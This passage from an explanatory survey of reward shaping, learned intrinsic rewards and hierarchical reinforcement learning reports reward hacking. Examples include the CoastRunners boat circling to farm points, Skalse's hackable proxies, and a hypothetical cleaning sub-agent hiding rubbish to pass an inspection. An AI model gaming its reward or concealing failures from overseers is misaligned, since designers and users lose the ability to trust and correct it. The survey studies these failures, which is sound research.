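which is the same number. After the same experience, the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state. Because this difference is the same for every action, both learners choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that they choose by comparing values, as most do.

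A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. Potential-based shaping lets the agent's own estimates influence the reward while still allowing experience to correct them. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence is no longer exact if the potential changes during learning, because an initial guess cannot include later revisions. They find that, under the usual conditions, changing the potential affects how a single agent explores but not the policy it finally learns.

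A good first guess can save a lot of time. Klassen points out that if the potential equalled the true optimal values, the best achievable return from every state would become zero and learning would be easy. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. There was no discounting, so each flag earned a bonus of t/5. The state recorded which flags the agent already had, so it could not collect the same bonus twice. This is a reward for subgoals that does not change the goal.

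A bad guess can waste just as much time. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with problem size to first find the goal. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but training may stop long before the agent finds that policy. In deep learning, even changes that should make no difference can matter. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping.

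### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent supply the potential. At each stage of training, the potential is the agent's current estimate of a state's value multiplied by a constant η. In effect, the agent is rewarded for reaching states it already estimates to be good, which sounds like it could reinforce its mistakes.

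Bahrpeyma cautions that when the potential depends on the learner's internal estimates, Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies to an enlarged problem that includes those estimates, and not automatically to the original task. Adamczyk and colleagues prove separately that, for agents that store their values in a table, learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final estimates differ from the true values by the same amount for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the same.

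With γ = 0.99, the upper limit for η is about 0.005. The smallest non-zero value the researchers tested on 40 Atari games was 0.5, about a hundred times larger, so the proof does not cover their results. Performance improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in only 6. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best non-zero η for each game after seeing the scores.

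*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to help construct the potential. Errors in the model's estimates of how close the agent is to the goal do not change the best policy, as long as final states have zero potential.

This is an unusually strong protection for an agent that defines its own rewards. A self-defined bonus of this form can speed up or slow down learning, but it cannot make a worse policy the best one. Designers who want a bonus to change the best policy have to give up this guarantee, as does anyone who replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem does not cover learned reward models or reward code from a language model unless their output is added to the task reward in the required form. If the task reward is itself wrong, a bonus of this form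 preserves the wrong goal.

### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that, like the bicycle agent 18 years earlier, learned to go in circles for reward. It was playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

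Krakovna and colleagues, who also list the flipped Lego block case, treat the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This makes sense if the task is to finish the race and the targets are there to encourage progress. As with the bicycle, the agent could collect the points repeatedly without losing any.

OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, assuming it would reflect success in the race, so the points were the task reward rather than a bonus added to a reward for finishing. Adding a potential-based bonus would not have changed the best policy, which was to circle in the lagoon. The designers would first have had to reward finishing. They could then have used the number of targets currently knocked down as a potential, and the agent would have lost its bonus whenever the targets reappeared.

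### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Ng and colleagues asked which rewards are safe to add to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues studied proxies, which replace the true reward, and called the safe ones unhackable. They proved that when the agent may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the whole ranking.

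Random choice makes it possible for the cleaning robot to raise its own score while lowering the designers'. The robot rewards itself for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, which seemed harmless because no switch from one fixed plan to another could have this effect. Suppose, however, that it starts with a plan to clean all three rooms with probability 5/6 and otherwise do nothing. This plan is worth 2.5 on average to the designers and about 1.67 to the robot. If the robot switches to always cleaning just the attic and the bedroom, its new plan is worth 2 to both.

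Skalse and colleagues use such mixtures in a general argument. Their agent chooses at random, at the start, between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Under either reward, any other policy is worth the same as some mixture of the two. For the robot, cleaning the attic and the bedroom is worth the same as a 100% chance of the best plan under its own reward, but only a 67% chance under the designers'. Any mixture between those two figures, such as the 83% one above, produces a reversal. The two rewards avoid reversals only if they equate each policy with the same mixture, and then they rank all policies identically.

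This argument needs policies that can commit to a random choice at the start, but a more technical proof covers policies that choose afresh in each state. The theorem still applies if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain a continuous range of policies.

Skalse and colleagues' proof that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist covers only finite sets of policies, such as all policies without randomness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. If each policy is represented as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair of rewards is hackable apart from the two trivial exceptions. The paper regards the omission as a minor oversight.

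Even when a safe proxy exists, it can still be hard to recognise. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the designers, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room. With fixed plans, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the robot still prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the designers, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

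Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict the policies an agent can adopt or limit how hard it optimises. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Their definition of hackability is conservative. It would count a dishwashing reward as hackable because a policy exists that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

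*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that depends more on what happens in training. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated over the states and actions that a base policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation. The paper proves that keeping the new policy close to the base policy can prevent this. Developers of language models usually do so by penalising changes in action probabilities. In four realistic settings, including training from human feedback, it worked better to penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

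## Rewards found by search and learning, 1991 to 2019

Potential-based shaping keeps a bad bonus from changing which policy is best, but it doesn't show how to choose a good bonus. From 1990, some researchers rewarded agents for learning about their surroundings, whatever the task. Others later used computer search to find the internal reward that made an agent perform best, and accepted that this reward might change which policy the agent preferred.

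### Curiosity

An agent that cannot find any task reward can still be rewarded for encountering things it fails to predict. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first reward of this kind to 1990. The agent has a world model, a neural network that predicts its next observation, and its intrinsic reward is proportional to the model's error. The agent gets no reward where the model is already accurate, so it moves on to unfamiliar places, where its observations improve the model.

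This reward has a weakness, because some errors never go away. Suppose the agent can watch two lamps, one that flashes in a pattern and one that goes on or off at random at every step. The model predicts the probability that a lamp will be on, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for on and 0 for off. If it starts by guessing 0.5, its error is 0.25 for both lamps. With practice the error for the patterned lamp falls to 0, but the model can never do better than 0.25 on the random one. The agent therefore earns most by watching the random lamp forever, although it has nothing left to learn there. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static.

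*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead rewarded the agent for expected improvement in its predictions. Under this reward, usually called learning progress, the agent receives a total of 0.25 from the patterned lamp while its model learns the pattern, and nothing afterwards. It receives nothing on average from the random lamp. Without discounting, the improvements add up to the starting error minus the final error, so no single lamp can supply reward indefinitely.

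The 1991 system used four networks and Q-learning. In an artificial environment with random events, Schmidhuber found that it could do better than earlier systems, which gathered data for their world models by methods such as random search. But progress is harder to measure than error. The error in predicting a random lamp rises and falls by chance, and an agent that averages over too few steps will mistake a chance drop in error for learning. Even a perfect measure of progress has no connection with the designers' objective. A cleaning robot with this reward might study the lamps and then the curtains instead of cleaning the floors.

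### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for rewards that serve an outside objective, and took evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but what animals find rewarding includes food, exploration and play. Singh and colleagues treated the choice of such rewards as a search problem with four ingredients: a learning agent A, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward is

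r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum is over the candidate rewards r, h is the history that results when agent A learns from reward r in one of the environments, and E is the average over environments and chance events.

This involves one search inside another. The outer search chooses a reward and can exploit what all the environments have in common. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which picks up the details of its particular environment. If the candidates include a reward that directly measures fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that one, and it may do better because the definition counts everything the agent does while it is still learning.

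### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a 6×6 grid that barriers divide into four quarters, with gaps to pass through. Food is in one corner and water in another. These corners differ between lifetimes but stay the same within each lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going back to the water.

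The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Each candidate was therefore a set of four numbers between −1 and 1, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. For each one they simulated Q-learning agents in a sample of environments and averaged the fitness. Even one lifetime per candidate would take 243 million steps. This was the best reward they found:

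| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter more than the 1.0, which seems to favour thirst but applies only if thirst returns in the single step after a meal. Singh and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows, here 0.04, the thirst penalty. They grouped the candidates by this penalty and took the highest fitness in each group, which peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every candidate that beat the best purely fitness-based reward had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties gave an improvement.

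The thirst penalty rewards the agent as soon as it drinks, when it would otherwise benefit only after walking to the food. But a reward that puts too much weight on thirst discourages the agent from leaving the water to eat, because it would have to walk back thirsty instead of drinking as soon as it became thirsty. Some candidate rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did. Those agents would have looked successful without the separate measure of fitness, but they ate too rarely to score well on it.

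The simplest candidates, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. Q-learning started with estimates near zero, so a small negative reward for each hungry step makes the actions an agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages it to try new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect. The best fitness-based reward could use negative numbers and still did worse than the reward with a thirst penalty, so better exploration of this kind does not explain the whole gain.

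In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry beside a newly opened box and −0.05 for most other hungry states. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. The search selected this reward because opening empty boxes led to more food later, though an observer might call the behavior play or curiosity.

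Here too, a reward could encourage a behavior too strongly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in a longer account, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that some candidate rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, which left them stopping less often to eat.

### Rewards for bounded agents

Designers who care only about food can get more of it by rewarding the agent for something else. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), explains this by the agent's limits. An agent with no limits would find the policy with the highest expected return for whatever reward it received, so with the designers' own reward it would do as well as any agent could. A different reward can help only a bounded agent, one that is short of time, memory, foresight or knowledge.

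Sorg tested this with a simulated bird that hunts a worm on a 3×3 grid divided into three corridors. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needs to look eight steps ahead to find the worm. Sorg searched for reward functions that combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation.

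With no look-ahead, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. With a look-ahead of eight steps or more, the designers' reward was already optimal and the bonus added nothing. With one to seven steps, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of look-ahead.

The bonus mattered even more when the bird could not see the worm from a distance and did not remember where it had already looked. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps, a bird with the fitness-based reward ate 1.1 worms on average, one moving at random ate 60.5, and one with the best reward ate 408.7. The bird with the fitness-based reward got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. A potential-based bonus would not have solved this, since its influence fades as the agent learns and this bird has to explore all its life. In longer runs, Sorg found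 that the forgetful bird with the best reward ate about 65% as many worms per step as a bird that kept track of where it had looked, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory.

The best reward depends on the agent's limits. In another of Sorg's worlds, the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both cells of a dark room. With the designers' reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the agent for visiting places where its model made errors, the opposite of the 1990 curiosity reward. A small bonus for unfamiliar actions ensured that the agent built a model. This agent ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designers' reward and 0.0903 for the best policy that avoids the room.

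### When the agent becomes more capable

A reward that makes up for an agent's weakness may do harm once the weakness is gone, as Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows. The agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designers, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

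In a lifetime of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to make the effort worthwhile. The best reward for these lifetimes strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, the reverse of the designers' preference. At 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms.

If the designers choose the reward for a 25,000-step life and then run the agent for 50,000 steps, it will keep eating worms, and more practice can only make it better at avoiding fish. In Sorg's comparison, an agent with the reward chosen for 26,000 steps had overtaken it by step 50,000. Greater ability should have much the same effect as a longer life, because a faster learner needs less time to profit from fishing. Sorg's results are consistent with this, since agents that took more random actions found fishing harder to learn and needed longer lives before the best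 reward favoured it.

Other compensating rewards would probably do less harm. A more capable agent in the hungry-thirsty world still has to drink to eat, and a penalty of 0.04 is small compared with the reward for a meal. The dark-room penalty might even disappear by itself. If the agent gained a sensor that worked in the room and went in often enough to find out, its prediction errors there would shrink, and so would the penalty. The penalty on fish, however, would stay the same even if the agent became able to fish well.

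Sorg also gives a human example, from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people remain afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. Evolution may have given people a general fear of snakes because they are bad at telling snakes apart and mistakes can be fatal. According to Singh and colleagues, Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an agent that fully understood the world would leave more descendants if it valued only descendants, but that valuing steps such as eating helps agents that lack this understanding.

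### Adjusting the reward while the agent learns

Designers could avoid an outdated reward by adjusting it as the agent changes, but exhaustive search is too slow for that and works only for rewards defined by a few numbers. Sorg's thesis includes a faster method for agents that plan with a model, which improves the reward step by step during the agent's life. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a version for agents that learn a policy directly. Researchers searched for the reward from outside the agent in the 2009 experiments, but in these later methods part of the agent adjusts the reward while the agent learns, which makes the reward self-defined.

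The agent has a policy network with weights θ and a reward network with weights η. The reward network gives an intrinsic reward for each action in each state. Write Jₑₓ for the expected return from the task's own, extrinsic reward, and Jₑₓ₊ᵢₙ for the expected return when the intrinsic reward, multiplied by a constant λ, is added to it. After each stretch of experience the agent makes two updates:

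θ′ = θ + α ∇θ Jₑₓ₊ᵢₙ(θ)

η′ = η + β ∇η Jₑₓ(θ′)

α and β are the step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the return fastest. The agent trains its policy on both rewards but adjusts the intrinsic reward only to raise the extrinsic return.

The intrinsic reward affects the extrinsic return only through the policy, so the second gradient is a product:

∇η Jₑₓ = ∇θ′ Jₑₓ · ∇η θ′

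The first factor measures how a change in the new policy would affect the extrinsic return. The second measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the policy update just made. The reward network increases its reward for an action if a higher reward would have made the policy choose that action more often, and choosing it more often would raise the extrinsic return. This calculation strictly needs fresh experience from the new policy, but Zheng and colleagues reuse the old experience and correct for how much more or less likely the new policy makes each action.

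A made-up example with one policy weight, θ, shows the effect. Suppose the extrinsic return is 10 − (θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and the intrinsic return is ηθ. Both θ and η start at 0, α is 0.1, and β and λ are both 1. The first update moves θ to 0.6. At that point the extrinsic return rises by 4.8 per unit of θ, and each unit of η would have moved θ by 0.1, so η becomes 4.8 × 0.1 = 0.48. The next update moves θ to 1.128, compared with 1.08 without the intrinsic reward. If θ passes 3, raising it further lowers the extrinsic return, so η begins to fall.

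Zheng and colleagues added their intrinsic reward method to a standard learner on 15 Atari games, with the game score as extrinsic reward. The agent did better than the standard learner alone on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. This comparison somewhat favors their method, because they tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for each game and reported the best, while the standard learner kept its default settings. A cruder alternative, a small constant bonus for every step the agent survived, did better than their method on two games.

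They ran a second test with fixed settings on five simulated walking and running robots, which received their task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. In a harder version, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, so the task reward could influence it only through the reward network. Three of the five robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The reward network had evidently learned much more than a constant bonus, which would give a robot no reason to move forward.

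In this method the extrinsic return is a continuing check on the self-defined reward, but it cannot correct a faulty task reward. In the CoastRunners boat race, for example, the reward network would learn to encourage circling in the lagoon.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

The 2018 method judges the intrinsic reward by its effect on the next policy update, but exploration often costs reward now and pays off many episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a study first released in 2019, therefore judged it by the task reward an agent collects over its whole life:

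J(η) = E[G_life]

G_life is the discounted sum of task rewards over all the episodes of a life, and E averages over tasks and random starting policies. Within a life, the policy learns from the intrinsic reward alone. When the life ends, only the reward network carries over, and a new random policy starts on a new task.

That network receives the agent's whole history so far, including earlier episodes and their task rewards, so the rewards it gives can change as the agent learns more. The researchers still calculate how the intrinsic reward affects later policies, but doing so across thousands of updates would take too much computation, so they stop after a fixed number and use another network to estimate future task reward.

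They tested the method in small grid worlds, each designed to show whether the reward could capture a particular kind of knowledge. In the first, a hidden goal stayed in one place throughout the agent's 200-episode lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to keep returning there. Two hand-designed exploration rewards, one for visiting rarely visited places and one for curiosity, also made agents explore but hindered them after they found the goal.

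In the second world, object B was always worth zero or less, C zero or more, and A could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The learned reward discouraged B from the start, got the agent to try A and C, and then favoured whichever had turned out better. A third world added a key that was worth nothing in itself but opened the boxes containing the rewards. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while the learned reward led agents to the key first.

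The fourth world swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the behaviour that was then best. This made the policy less fixed and helped the agent adapt after the change. The penalty lowers task reward in the short run and helps only if the swap happens on schedule. If the values stayed the same, the agent would abandon a good policy.

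A learned reward specifies what to aim for, but each new agent still has to learn how to get there. Zheng and colleagues compared it with RL², a method that carries over a trained policy. When nothing changed between training and testing, RL² did better, because its agents already knew how to move around. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the movement actions, RL² did badly, while the learned reward still worked. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents that used Q-learning, neither of which was used in training it. But all these agents were simple and started from scratch in the same small worlds, so the result does not rule out a Fish-or-Bait reversal in a much more capable agent.

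Later researchers have kept the two-level idea and worked on its weak points. The 2018 method can't improve the intrinsic reward if the agent never receives any task reward, because the gradient is then zero. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has the agent design its own reward as it learns by combining learned intrinsic rewards with exploration bonuses, and tests this in small worlds with and without distracting states. David Silver, a co-author of the lifetime study, and Richard Sutton have since proposed a similar two-level design for far more capable agents, with user feedback instead of a task score.

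## Deep hierarchical agents and the hope of easier oversight, 2016 to 2022

Each manager in the 1993 feudal system kept a table of values for its region of a maze. Tables don't work for a video game or a walking robot, because the agent almost never meets the same state twice. In the late 2010s researchers replaced them with deep neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. A manager could then pick its subgoals from a continuous space instead of a short list of orders. Some safety researchers hoped that such hierarchies would let people supervise an agent by judging only its largest decisions.

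### Subgoals as directions

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent, FuN, that learns Atari games from the screen. Its manager turns each screen into a list of numbers that describes the state of the game. It then gives the worker a subgoal, which is a direction in which those numbers should change over the next ten steps. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, can also be useful in many places.

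The worker's intrinsic reward measures how well its recent movement matches its recent orders:

rₜ = (1/c) [cos(sₜ − sₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁) + … + cos(sₜ − sₜ₋c, gₜ₋c)]

Here c is 10, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the direction the agent moved and the direction the manager set. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A worker that goes north-east when the manager set east earns about 0.71. The cosine doesn't depend on distance, so a worker that moves a short way east earns as much as one that moves a long way east.

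Dayan and Hinton hid the task reward from their workers, but FuN's worker maximises the task reward plus a multiple of the intrinsic reward. In tests on several games, a version whose worker received only the intrinsic reward did worse than the full system.

The manager learns from the task reward alone, by the rule

∇gₜ = (Rₜ − Vₜ) ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ),

where Rₜ is the return the agent obtained and Vₜ is the return the manager predicted. If the return is higher than predicted, the update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved, and if it is lower, away from it. The manager can therefore learn even when the worker went the wrong way, whereas the 1993 system had to discard such experience. A simpler design would train both levels as one network on the task reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the subgoals would then lose their meaning and become mere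 internal signals, and a version they trained in this way performed much worse.

FuN's best-known result came from Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps and very sparse rewards. A standard network with memory needed more than 300 million steps to get through the first room, for a score of 400 points, and stayed at that score until about 900 million steps. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. Two of its learned subgoals roughly matched the ladder and the key that earlier researchers had picked by hand. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they show what each method could do when well tuned. The standard network did better than FuN on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

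### Subgoals as changes in what the agent observes

FuN's worker earns reward in a space that the manager is still learning, so early in training its subgoals mean little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that nothing guarantees the learned space will lead to optimal behaviour. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by using the agent's raw observations. They tested their agent, HIRO, on a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant. Every ten steps, HIRO's manager asks for a change in the position of the ant's body and limbs, and the worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

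rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Suppose, counting only the body's position, that the ant is at (0, 0) and the subgoal is a change of (3, 4). If it stays still, it earns −5. If it moves to (3, 0), it earns −4, and the subgoal for the next step becomes (0, 4), which keeps the target in the same place. This reward gives the worker feedback from its first step, long before it has reached any subgoal or the manager has learned which subgoals are useful.

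HIRO learns from stored experience, which goes out of date as the worker improves. An early record might show that the manager ordered the ant to go east and the ant fell over to the north. A worker that has since learned to walk would go east, so the record no longer shows what the order "east" achieves. HIRO keeps the recorded actions and their result but replaces the order with one that would probably lead the current worker to take those same actions. It chooses from ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

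In a task called Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into its own path, so it has to go round and push the block aside. With 10 million steps of training, HIRO succeeded in 92% of trials. It also succeeded in 99% of trials in a maze and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm to get across. A single-level agent made almost no progress. Without the replaced orders, HIRO still did quite well in the maze but fell well behind on the two tasks with blocks.

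Nachum and colleagues' imitation of FuN scored zero on all three tasks. This is weak evidence against FuN, because they had no access to its code and rebuilt only some of its parts.

### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

A manager that can choose any state as a subgoal can also choose an impossible one. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, deal with this directly in an agent called Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC, which they developed independently of HIRO. In HAC, a subgoal is a state that the level below must reach within H actions. Every level has the same simple reward:

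r = 0 if the agent has reached the goal state, and −1 otherwise.

HAC trains each manager as if the workers below it were already perfect. If the manager sets state A as the worker's goal and the worker ends up in state B, the agent stores the event as though the manager had set B. The record stays accurate however much the worker later improves. HAC also stores copies of each attempt with the goal replaced by a state the agent reached, so every attempt supplies at least one example of success.

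These records cover only places that the worker has reached within H actions. The manager therefore has no data to correct its value estimates for more distant states, and if some are too high, it will start setting subgoals the worker cannot reach. To prevent this, HAC tests some of its subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without its usual exploration noise, and if it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a reward of −H. With H = 5, this penalty equals that for five ordinary subgoals. Agents without these tests did much worse, as did agents that penalised every missed subgoal, including those missed while the worker was exploring.

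HAC was the first method to train three levels at once on tasks with continuous states and actions. In every task Levy and colleagues tried, three levels did better than two, and two did better than one. HAC with two levels also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared HAC's and HIRO's ways of rewriting old records inside a single system, and HIRO's worked better on an ant maze.

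### Options that last one step or the whole episode

The option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, has no explicit subgoals, unlike FuN, HIRO and HAC. It trains its options, and the policy that chooses among them, on the task reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that options trained this way tend to degenerate. Either one option takes over the whole task, or the agent switches options at every step, so each option lasts only a single action.

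The task reward penalizes neither outcome. An agent that makes a new choice at every step can be optimal, so the task reward gives it no reason to keep its options long or to use more than one. The option-critic's rule for ending an option makes the problem worse. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) explains that the rule compares the value of the current option with the value of choosing again. Since the agent can choose the same option again, choosing again never has a lower value than continuing, if the agent chooses well.

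*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a "deliberation cost", a penalty for switching options. If the penalty is 0.05, the agent should switch only when it expects to gain more than 0.05. With this penalty, options lasted longer and ended mostly at intersections, where the agent had a choice to make. But the preference for long options now comes from the designers, who also have to decide how large the penalty should be. Degenerate options remain a problem in 2026, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* proposes an adaptive switching cost.

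### How much the hierarchy itself contributed

Hierarchical agents were solving tasks on which single-level agents made no progress, but it was unclear why. A manager makes fewer decisions, so the learning algorithm has to trace reward back through fewer steps. Its decisions are also more meaningful than joint movements, which might make them easier to learn from. Or the hierarchy might explore better, because a simulated ant that heads for one place for ten steps gets further than one that moves at random.

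Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated these explanations on four ant tasks. They trained an ordinary single-level "shadow agent" alongside HIRO, drawing 30% of its experience from HIRO and 70% from its own attempts. The shadow agent matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps rather than from one step at a time. It should have lagged behind if hierarchy mainly made learning easier. A single-level agent that summed rewards in the same way but had none of HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

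They then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method alternates between two single-level agents, one trained on the task reward and the other to reach random places. The other method trains five agents on the task reward and regularly picks one at random to act. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. So on these tasks, most of the benefit came from exploration, and even randomly chosen subgoals could provide it.

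Nachum and colleagues note that they studied only a few designs and tasks and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer its skills to new tasks. They also defined subgoals by the ant's position, which suited these tasks well. A hierarchy might matter more where useful subgoals are harder to describe.

This result suggests a safer way to use self-set subgoals. An agent can pursue them to gather experience and then, like the shadow agent, train its final policy on the designers' reward. A badly chosen subgoal would waste time and might cause damage during exploration, but it would not become the final agent's goal.

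### Sparse judgement at the top, dense rewards below

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed hierarchy as an answer to a problem it calls scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers might care how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training attempt. They have to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy that test by hiding the mess.

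The top agent in a hierarchy would make a few abstract decisions and receive the user's time-consuming judgement only occasionally. It would pass each decision to a sub-agent, along with a synthetic reward for carrying it out correctly, and the sub-agent could delegate in turn. Suppose a job takes 10,000 movements, and each level makes one decision for every ten made by the level below. With three levels of managers above the worker, the top agent makes ten decisions per job. If the user judges each job once, that judgement is shared among ten decisions, instead of 10,000 in a single-level agent. The lower levels would still have plenty of synthetic reward to learn from. Amodei and colleagues thought hierarchical agents were particularly promising when combined with neural networks.

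"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) notes in a footnote that sub-agents may act in ways that do not serve the top agent's real goals, just as the top agent may not serve the human's. If so, the problem of misaligned goals recurs at every level of the hierarchy, and the human sees only the top agent.

The proposal therefore needs synthetic rewards that match the top agent's goals. Suppose the top agent orders a sub-agent to empty the bins and rewards it when they are empty. The sub-agent can earn this reward by tipping the rubbish behind a cupboard. If the user finds the rubbish, the top agent gets a low mark for the whole job and has to work out which order was at fault. It also needs a better order to give, and the manager in Dietterich's two-door room had none. If the user never finds the rubbish, no level of the hierarchy corrects the sub-agent.

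The sub-agents must also be able to learn from synthetic rewards alone. The workers in HIRO and HAC did so, but their subgoals were physical states that a program can check exactly, and a program can't check in the same way whether an office is clean. FuN's workers did better when they also received the task reward. Under human oversight, the task reward would be the user's judgement, which the hierarchy is supposed to reduce the need for.

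None of these experiments measured whether a hierarchy reduces the number of human judgements an agent needs. HIRO's ant earned task reward throughout for getting closer to its target. HAC learned from sparse rewards, but a program computed them and could also compute them for any goal that HAC substituted afterwards. If hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration, the agent will more often reach results worth judging, but someone will still have to judge them.

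### Keeping the designers' reward inside each subtask

A sub-agent has less room to work against the main task if its own reward includes the main task's reward. This is the idea behind the reward-respecting subtasks that Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2022. As in the 1999 work on options, the option earns the task reward while it runs, plus an extra value for the state where it stops. If it stops after K steps in state S_K, it maximises the expected value of

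R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K).

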